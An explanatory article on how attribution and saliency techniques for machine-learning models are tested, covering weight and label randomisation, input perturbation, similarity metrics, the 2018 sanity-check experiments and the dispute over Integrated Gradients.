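# How explanation techniques for machine-learning models are tested: weights, data, architecture, inputs, metrics and behaviour

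## Explanation techniques and why they need testing

An explanation technique takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input, and returns an account of what the model responded to. If an image classifier labels a photograph "junco" (a small bird), a technique might return a second picture of the same size, bright where the pixels counted most towards that label. Developers use these pictures to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might consult one before acting on a model's diagnosis. Both uses require the picture to reflect the model accurately. Usually nobody can check this directly, and some popular techniques produce nearly the same picture whatever the model has learned. Researchers have therefore begun to test the techniques.

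### Models and attribution maps

Let $f$ be the trained model and $\theta$ its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ has $d$ features, such as pixels or words, and $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class, here "junco". An explanation $E(f, x)$ is a function of both the model and the input. Most of the techniques below return an attribution map (or saliency map), which scores each feature's contribution to the output.

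Other explanation techniques synthesise images that show what one unit of a network responds to, or use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activations into separate features. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes highlighted input words, free-text reasons and chain-of-thought reasoning (the steps a model writes out before its answer).

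### The main attribution techniques

The simplest map is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The gradient fails as an explanation where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the switch-like unit found in most image networks. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the curve is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient assigns zero importance to the network's only input.

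Input times gradient multiplies each entry by the feature's own value:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, multiplying the gradient by the input gives $w_i x_i$, exactly the term that each feature adds to the score. When the input is a photograph, this method also copies some of the photograph into the map, because a pixel with the value 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever its gradient is.

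Software computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer. Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters this signal at every ReLU. If $R^{l+1}$ is the signal that reaches the unit from above and $f^{l}$ is the unit's activation, the signal sent further down is

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

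so only positive signals through active units survive. The attraction was visual: Springenberg and colleagues reported "cleaner visualizations" than an earlier method gave. The price, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out, is that the technique cannot identify features that count against a class. There was an early sign of a worse problem. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, ran Guided Backpropagation on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "cat" and the map for "dog" came out almost the same.

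Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat-curve problem. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the technique averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. If $s_i(t)$ is the gradient's entry for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, the feature's score is

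$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 s_i(t)\, dt$$

In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM, the technique that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the $Z$ grid positions and adds the grids up:

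$$E_{\text{CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The outer ReLU keeps only regions that raise the score. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph. Tests often include two derived techniques. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps produced from many noisy copies of the input.

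LIME and SHAP need no gradients. They query the model on altered copies of the input and build a simple stand-in, or local surrogate, that approximates the model around $x$. Let $z$ be a string of ones and zeros that records which pieces of the input (words, or patches of similar pixels) remain in a copy, and let $h_x(z)$ be that copy. Both techniques use the surrogate $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ and report the coefficients $\phi_i$ as the attributions. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, finds them by weighted regression:

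$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many pieces the explanation may mention. The surrogate's form restricts what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

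Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the additive surrogate but took the coefficients from cooperative game theory. Their SHAP values add the pieces one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output when piece $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

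Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ pieces, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the pieces in $S$ are known. The number of subsets doubles with every added piece, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a LIME-style regression with a particular choice of $\pi_x$.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, how convincing it is to people. If a developer trains a text generator on human-written reasons and attaches it to a classifier, the generated reasons will be fluent and sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend together with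 a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, which may be worse than no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude human labels of the "right" evidence, because a technique has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights do not show what the model relied on.

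Much of the literature has been less strict. Lundberg and Lee, for instance, argued from plausibility when they listed closer agreement with human intuition among SHAP's merits. The temptation to argue this way is stronger with language models because they write well. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training on human feedback may make models' self-explanations less faithful. Sun compared several kinds of highlighted-text explanation and found a tension between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with human annotators.

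Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and on some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a technique is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Why there is no correct explanation to compare with

There is no known correct explanation to test against, even though the weights are on file and a computer can log every step of the calculation. That log is what needs explaining. An explanation compresses it, and there is no agreed rule for how to do so. Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty algebraically, as an attribution map with $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, completeness gives a single equation in 10,000 unknowns.

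Very simple models show the same thing. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and determines the output all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline also affects the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets 1/2, but with baseline $(1, 0)$, the second feature gets all the credit. Both results are correct because each explains the change in output from a different starting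 point.

One response is to set axioms, such as completeness, and accept only techniques that satisfy them. This rules out some techniques, but Wang and colleagues warn that a technique may satisfy the axioms and still produce nothing useful.

Common sense is not a reliable test of an explanation either, because the model may not follow common sense. In one case, a classifier used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. An explanation that highlights the snow could be wrong, or it could accurately show what a flawed model relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of had this problem of confusing faults in the model with faults in the explanation technique.

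### Why looking at the maps misleads

For years researchers judged attribution maps largely by looking at them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how little this establishes by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, labels or predicted class, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps from several attribution techniques, especially Guided Backpropagation. The strongest edges in a photograph of a bird often outline the bird, so a viewer who expects the classifier to have used the bird's shape will take the outline as confirmation.

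Part of the resemblance comes from the structure of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a minimal network in which one 3-by-3 filter $w$ passes over the image, a ReLU follows at each position, and the network adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then a sum of filter weights, and which weights enter the sum depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. Inside a uniform patch of sky, the same ones are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant and the map is flat. Where sky meets feathers, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too and a line appears in the map. This happens even when the filter's weights are random.

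### The logic of a sanity check

When researchers have no correct explanation to compare against, they can still test an explanation by changing one thing whose importance they know, recomputing the explanation and comparing the two results. Some tests change something that should matter, such as the model's weights. A developer who wants to debug a model needs an explanation that depends on the learned weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation substantially. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have contained information about what the model learned. Guided Backpropagation failed in this way in the 2018 experiments.

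Explanations can also be tested with changes that should not matter. For example, noise too faint to affect the prediction should not greatly change the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues further require that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output on every input, however differently they are built. This requirement is more open to dispute because, although it suits someone who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, someone interested in how a network computes its answer might want different explanations for differently built networks.

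Adebayo and colleagues describe all such tests in terms of invariances, meaning changes that leave an explanation the same. An invariance makes a technique unsuitable only for tasks that require sensitivity to that change. For example, a map that doesn't depend on a model's weights might still reveal something about the model's architecture.

Passing a randomisation check therefore proves little about a technique, although failing one is informative. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the model's weights and print the resulting noise as an attribution map. Any change to the weights would produce an entirely new map, so the program would pass the weight test perfectly even though its maps explain nothing. The gradient, a less artificial example, passed the 2018 weight test but gives a score of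 0 to the only input of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

A sanity check needs a number for how far a map has changed. Three measures recur.

Spearman rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares their order. If $r_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other, then for $n$ pixels without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

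The maps $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$ and $(90, 6, 2)$ have $\rho = 1$ because they rank the pixels in the same order. Researchers compute $\rho$ on either the signed scores or their absolute values, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, $(3, -2, 1)$ and $(-3, 2, -1)$ have $\rho = -1$ on signed scores and $\rho = 1$ on absolute values.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps and compares average brightness, contrast and local pattern. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

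$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final figure is the average over all windows. A slightly brighter copy of a detailed map scores just under 1, and a copy with its pixels shuffled scores near 0.

The third measure compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells, tallies the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' tallies. In the usual version, a map and its photographic negative have a HOG correlation of 1 because their edges lie in the same places, although their signed rank correlation is $-1$.

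Adebayo and colleagues tested these measures on unrelated pictures by comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero. But noise is an easy comparison, and two maps that trace the outline of the same bird can score well above zero on SSIM or HOG even if they have only the photograph in common.

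## The six groups of evaluation studies

Studies that test explanation techniques fall into six groups according to their procedure. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights and its training labels, and noted that many other transformations were worth investigating. Researchers have also cut connections inside networks, added noise to inputs or deleted parts of them, scored explanations with formulas, and observed what people could do with the explanations.

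| Group | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | What a good explanation should do | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight manipulation | Some or all of the learned weights, usually to random values | Architecture, input, explanation technique | Change substantially | The explanation does not depend on what the model learned |
| Data randomisation | The training data, by shuffling the labels or planting a cue, followed by training a new model | Architecture, training procedure, test input, technique | Differ from the original explanation or, with a planted cue, point to the cue | The explanation does not reflect the link between inputs and labels that the model learned |
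| Architecture manipulation | The connections, so that some inputs cannot reach the output | Input, remaining weights, technique | Give the disconnected inputs a score of zero | The technique credits inputs that had no effect |
| Input perturbation | The input, by adding faint noise or removing features | Model, technique | Stay nearly the same under noise, and rank highest the features whose removal matters most | The explanation is unstable or ranks features wrongly, unless the altered input itself misled the model |
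| Metrics | Nothing: a formula turns the explanation into a number | Model, input, explanation | Score better than a random explanation | The explanation lacks the property in question, if the formula measures that property |
| Behavioural assessment | What people see, for example by showing the explanation to only half of them | Model, task | Help people do the task better | People cannot use the explanation for this task, although it may still be faithful |

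The criterion for passing also depends on the kind of explanation. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) also randomises weights and labels, but it tests explanations that come with an estimate of uncertainty. These pass only if the uncertainty rises as the model loses information.

### One small model, six tests

A model with two inputs is small enough to take through all six groups by hand. Let

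$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

and take the input $x = (1, 2)$, so that the output is 5. There are three maps to compare: the gradient, $(3, 1)$; input times gradient, $(3, 2)$; and a map that merely copies the input, $(1, 2)$. The copy does not depend on the model at all, so a good test should reject it. Some of the tests involve training, so suppose that a developer fitted the model by least squares to three examples: $(1, 0)$ with label 3, $(0, 1)$ with label 1, and $(1, 1)$ with label 4.

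| Test | Desired result | Gradient | Input times gradient | Copy of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, here −1 and 2 | A changed map | (−1, 2) | (−1, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Shuffled labels | A changed map | (1, 3) | (1, 6) | (1, 2) |
| Connection to $x_2$ cut | 0 for $x_2$ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Top-ranked feature set to 0 | The largest fall from 5 | Falls to 2 | Falls to 2 | Falls to 3 |
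| Squared distance from the effects of removal, (3, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Reader predicts the output for $x_1 = 0$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The copy comes last in every row, as it should. Small changes to the tests can alter the results, however.

A single draw of random weights can mislead. If the new weights had been 5 and 1, the gradient map would still have ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$, and a comparison of ranks would have shown no change. For this reason, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 361 papers, recommends several randomisation runs. Repeated draws also show a difference between the two gradient-based maps. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the gradient map ranks each feature first (by absolute value) half the time, but input times gradient ranks $x_2$ first about 70% of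 the time because $x_2$ is the larger input.

The shuffled labels in the table come from swapping the labels of the first two examples, so that $(1, 0)$ has label 1 and $(0, 1)$ has label 3. Least squares fits the new data exactly, with weights 1 and 3. Unlike the model with random weights, this model has learned something from its data, but the relationship it learned is false. Nauta and colleagues point out that neural networks can also memorise random labels, although their accuracy on new data is then no better than guessing.

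Both kinds of randomisation show only whether a map changes. Cutting the connection to $x_2$ reduces the model to $3x_1$, so the map's entry for $x_2$ should be 0. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) applies this idea to image networks. Its strictest test passes each image in a grid through the network separately and gives each its own final classifier, so only one image can influence a given score. Such tests check only the disconnected inputs, so in the small model a map of $(100, 0)$ would also pass.

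The result of the removal test depends on what "removing" a feature means. The table sets the feature to zero. If the experimenter instead replaces it with its average over the training examples, which is 2/3 for both features, removing $x_1$ lowers the output to 4, removing $x_2$ lowers it to about 3.67, and the copy scores best. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) showed the same problem in practice. Changing the removal rule could make any one of three attribution techniques score best, and the winner tended to be the technique that most resembled the rule. Faint noise, the other kind of input perturbation, does not expose the copy either. Changing one input by 0.01 moves no score in any of the three maps by more than 0.03, so all three are stable.

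Metrics involve a similar choice. Input times gradient gets a perfect score in the table because its entries are exactly the effects of setting each feature to zero. If the metric instead used the effects of raising each feature by 1, which are 3 and 1, the gradient would score a perfect 0, input times gradient 1 and the copy 5. Both gradient-based maps are correct, but for different changes to the features. Some metrics reward conciseness, for example by measuring the top feature's share of the total score. That share is 75% for the gradient, 67% for the copy and 60% for input times gradient, so the copy ranks second even though it contains no information about the model.

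The last row of the table assumes a reader who knows that the output is 5, sees one map, and treats each score as that feature's contribution. To predict the output without $x_1$, this reader subtracts the score for $x_1$ from 5. If the question is about $x_2$ instead, the right answer is 3 and the ranking changes. The reader gets 3 from both input times gradient and the copy, but 4 from the gradient. The copy gives the right answer only because the weight on $x_2$ happens to be 1. The gradient gives the wrong answer only because the reader treats its score as a contribution, and someone who knew to multiply the score by the input value would answer correctly. A behavioural result therefore depends on the question and the reader's instructions as well as the explanation.

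Researchers call this task counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for the unchanged input. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) proposes both tasks for testing the explanations of a network that detects students "gaming the system".

### Where the groups overlap

Experimenters can manipulate weights, data, architecture and inputs, and they can measure the effects with metrics or behavioural assessment. Most studies need one manipulation and one measure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomise the weights of networks that locate objects in photographs. They compare the saliency maps with SSIM and by eye, using a scoring guide that, for example, adds a point if the map's texture changes and deducts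 one if the map looks like the output of an edge detector.

A study can also combine manipulations. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes earlier tests as manipulations of the input or of the model. In one of its examples, which does both, the experimenter shifts every input and adjusts the network so that its outputs stay exactly the same. In the small model, the experimenter could add 1 to each input and subtract 4 from the output. The output for the shifted input $(2, 3)$ is still 5 and the gradient is still $(3, 1)$, but input times gradient changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(6, 3)$. Input times gradient therefore fails a test that the gradient passes, although it did at least as well as the gradient in every row of the table.

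Retraining tests, such as those in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), span even more of the groups. The experimenter removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Refitting the small model without $x_1$ raises the squared error on the three examples from 0 to 13.5, while refitting it without $x_2$ raises the error only to 1.5. The test correctly identifies $x_1$ as the more useful feature in the data. But Nauta and colleagues object that retraining does not evaluate whether the explanation is correct for the original model. For example, the model refitted without $x_1$ has a weight of 2.5 on $x_2$, where the original had 1, and it still outputs 5 at $x = (1, 2)$.

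Some studies use a manipulation to test something other than an explanation technique. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) test metrics that score short text descriptions of what a single unit in a network responds to. They change the labels that mark which inputs contain a concept, and check whether each metric's score changes. A metric fails the test if its score stays the same. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) rewire networks to produce misleading feature visualisations and also measure how unaltered networks process ordinary ones, so their paper, *Don't trust your eyes*, belongs to two groups.

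The weights and architecture groups differ only slightly, since cutting the connection to $x_2$ is the same as setting its weight to zero. In practice, only the cut provides a correct score to compare with.

A few tests have no obvious place among the six groups. *AttributionLab* (2023) lists, alongside weight randomisation, a check that keeps the model and image the same but explains a different class, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with the cat and the dog. Another test runs a technique twice on the same model and input, changing only the technique's random seed, to see whether it gives the same answer. The white box check, as Nauta and colleagues call it, applies a technique to a model simple enough for its reasoning to be known. The worked example above is a test of this kind. These tests can go under metrics, since each yields a score, but this makes metrics a catch-all.

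### Grouping by desired property

The main alternative is to sort tests by the property that an explanation should have. Nauta and colleagues define twelve such properties, including correctness (faithfulness to the model), completeness, continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (explanations of different outcomes differ), compactness and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sort the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and list seven properties, including faithfulness, which they call fidelity. They also grade each metric by how far it intervenes in the model or the data.

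| Test | Main property in Nauta and colleagues | Property in Dembinsky and colleagues | Level of intervention in Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Correctness | Fidelity | Model intervention |
| Label randomisation | Contrastivity | Fidelity | Model intervention |
| Synthetic data with a known cue | Correctness | Fidelity and plausibility | Special data or model required |
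| Removing features in order of importance | Correctness | Fidelity | Input intervention |
| Faint noise | Continuity | Continuity | Input intervention |
| Size of the explanation | Compactness | Parsimony | Explanation only |

Grouping studies by property helps someone who has to choose a test. A bank that must give customers short, stable explanations can look up compactness and continuity. This grouping also shows which qualities researchers neglect. Among the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explanation technique, 73 measured exactly one property with numbers, often coherence, so many developers were measuring plausibility. Grouping by procedure hides this, because comparing a map with human annotations and comparing it with the effects of removal both count as metrics.

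The weakness of grouping tests by property is that it requires a judgement about what each test measures. Nobody disputes that label randomisation involves shuffling the labels, but researchers disagree about which property it tests. Nauta and colleagues place it under contrastivity, since the shuffled labels give the model a different target to learn. Dembinsky and colleagues place it under fidelity, together with weight randomisation.

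A property label can also make a result look more certain than it is. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that removing an important feature may leave the output unchanged if another feature carries the same information. A correct explanation would then get a low fidelity score. A description of the procedure, "we removed the top feature and the output did not change", is compatible with the explanation being either right or wrong.

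Many existing schemes classify some tests by the property they measure and others by how they work. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, has six categories. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that three of these are properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), while the others, such as randomisation, group tests that work in similar ways. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also lists complexity and robustness tests by what they measure and model randomisation by how it works.

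The levels of intervention in Dembinsky and colleagues are the closest of these arrangements to the six groups. The five levels are examining only the explanation, observing the model, altering the input, altering the model, and requiring special data or a special model. Weight randomisation, label randomisation and retraining all fall under altering the model, which obscures their differences. But the levels make one distinction clearer than the six groups do. Tests at the first three levels can assess a particular explanation of the model actually in use, while tests at the last two assess the technique under altered or specially arranged conditions. A weight-randomisation result therefore offers only indirect help to a doctor who wants to know whether the map for one patient's scan is right.

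The two reviews also cover behavioural assessment only briefly. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude studies with people, and Nauta and colleagues describe the methods of such studies only in a supplement. Of the 312 papers Nauta and colleagues counted, 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field where the model would be used. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing.

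Evaluations that leave people out can disagree with those that include them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that none of the faithfulness metrics it examined appeared to predict when attribution maps would be useful to people. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell which features it pointed to, better predicted where the maps would fail.

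## Weight manipulation: randomising what the model has learned

The model parameter randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, which ruins its outputs, and checks whether its explanations change too. An experimenter can also alter the weights so that the explanations change while the outputs stay almost the same.

### The procedure

Suppose the network has $L$ layers, numbered from the input, with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$. The experimenter computes the map $E_0$ for the trained network and one input. Next comes the damage: random numbers replace $\theta_L$, the weights of the output layer, and the experimenter computes a new map $E_1$ for the same input and the same class. Then $\theta_{L-1}$ goes as well, giving $E_2$, and so on until no learned weights are left. This is cascading randomisation. Its result is a curve

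$$s_k = \mathrm{sim}(E_0, E_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, L$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity measure such as rank correlation, averaged over many inputs. In independent randomisation the experimenter randomises one layer, leaves all the others as training left them, and restores that layer before moving on to the next.

The order of the cascade matters because layers do different jobs. In an image network, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers respond to larger patterns such as a beak, and the output layer combines these patterns into class scores. Randomising from the output down removes the link to the class first. After one step, the network still detects beaks, but a beak no longer counts specifically towards "junco". The edge detectors are randomised last. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows this sequence with a photograph of a sea lion, where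 the animal's structure faded from the map before the edges did. The step at which a map changes is a rough guide to which layers its content came from. A cascade that starts at the input, which Adebayo and colleagues also tried, is harder to interpret this way because a random first layer feeds meaningless signals to every layer above it.

The curve starts at 1, since $E_0$ is identical to itself. If a technique explains why the network favoured one class, the curve should fall steeply when the output layer is randomised and then stay near the similarity of two unrelated maps. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, found roughly this shape for a classifier whose class scores are sums of contributions from separate image patches. The similarity dropped below 0.5 once they had randomised the classification layer, and then levelled off. If a technique ignored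 the weights, the curve would stay at 1. The next section discusses, among other disputes, whether a good map must change so early, while the lower layers are still intact.

### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Each of its blocks contains filters of several sizes, so they randomised it block by block, in 17 steps, replacing the biases and normalisation settings along with the filter weights. They also tested a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (images of clothing). Before randomisation, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly and the fully connected one 98.7%. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform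 distribution gave the same results.

They compared maps by eye and with rank correlation, computed on both signed and absolute scores. For ImageNet they added SSIM and HOG, which suit natural photographs better than digits.

| Technique | By eye, as the cascade proceeds | By the numbers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | Signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Pass |
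| Grad-CAM | The map changes | SSIM stays high | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | No visible change | SSIM stays high | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No visible change | SSIM stays high | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, input times gradient | The bird's outline remains after several blocks | Absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG stay high; signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Depends on the measure |

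Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every architecture and dataset tested. Their maps also stayed almost the same under independent randomisation, whichever single layer Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In a medical example, the researchers took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and computed the Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. When they randomised all the weights and computed the map again, the two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who consulted such a map would be looking at a processed copy of the X-ray.

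Since Grad-CAM passed by itself, Guided Grad-CAM probably failed because of its other factor, the Guided Backpropagation map.

Grad-CAM's pass is less secure than later summaries suggest. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve was among the highest, along with those of the two techniques that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and mostly smooth, so the small windows that SSIM compares contain little detail. Still, a researcher who had used only SSIM would have failed all three techniques.

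### The dispute over Integrated Gradients

A shorter workshop paper from earlier in 2018 had reached a harsher conclusion than this split verdict on Integrated Gradients. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps for 200 test images per dataset and reported that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and in rank correlation. Even for the plain gradient, the correlation dropped at first and then held steady while they randomised much of the network.

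Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper. They traced the result for their technique to two choices in the analysis.

One was the treatment of black pixels. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero in any network, trained or not. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Once the analysis takes absolute values, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, and the two maps agree on every comparison between a black pixel and a brighter one. If a share $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large image is

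$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are, although the two networks' results have only the digit's location in common. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in a simulation with random vectors, and it explains the correlations of nearly 1 in the workshop paper's MNIST results.

They then recomputed the correlation for 50 MNIST images using only the pixels that were not black. This time it fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, and it levelled off at about 0.4. It could hardly go lower, because each score after randomisation is the pixel's brightness times an essentially random number, and the brightness doesn't change. Two maps made by multiplying one digit by two unrelated random vectors had an average correlation of 0.424. A good technique's curve therefore need not fall to zero,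 and a reader needs to know how low it could be expected to fall before judging the result.

The other choice was to take absolute values of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to 0.0 even with the black pixels included. In signed pictures of a handwritten 8, parts of the strokes flipped from positive to negative as the cascade randomised more layers. The sum of the scores also shrank, as completeness requires, because a randomised network no longer gives the original label a high score. This shrinkage isn't visible in the usual pictures because software stretches every map to the full range of brightness.

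Sundararajan and Taly had tested only one technique on one dataset, and they did not claim to show that attribution maps are trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown the opposite. The later *Sanity Checks* paper responded to the criticism by reporting both signed and absolute correlations, and its signed results for Integrated Gradients agree with theirs. The two groups still disagreed about what counts as the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues held that people look at pictures, and that properties such as the sum of the scores do not affect how people perceive them. Sundararajan and Taly partly conceded this, agreeing that careless visualisation can lose the information in the scores.

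Both positions are defensible because they concern different users. A program that reads signed scores receives numbers that depend on the weights. But a doctor looking at a heat map of absolute values mainly sees the shape of whatever is in the image, and would see much the same shape if the network had learned nothing.

### How a map survives randomisation

An untrained convolutional layer already picks out edges, as in the minimal network described earlier. Its random filters also preserve much other information. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites an experiment in which a linear classifier, using only an untrained network's features, misclassified 2% of MNIST digits. They conjectured that attribution maps mostly reflect these low-level features, which the architecture largely determines before training.

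That conjecture does not explain why the gradient changed while Guided Backpropagation did not, since both passed through the same random filters. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced the difference to Guided Backpropagation's rule of discarding negative signals.

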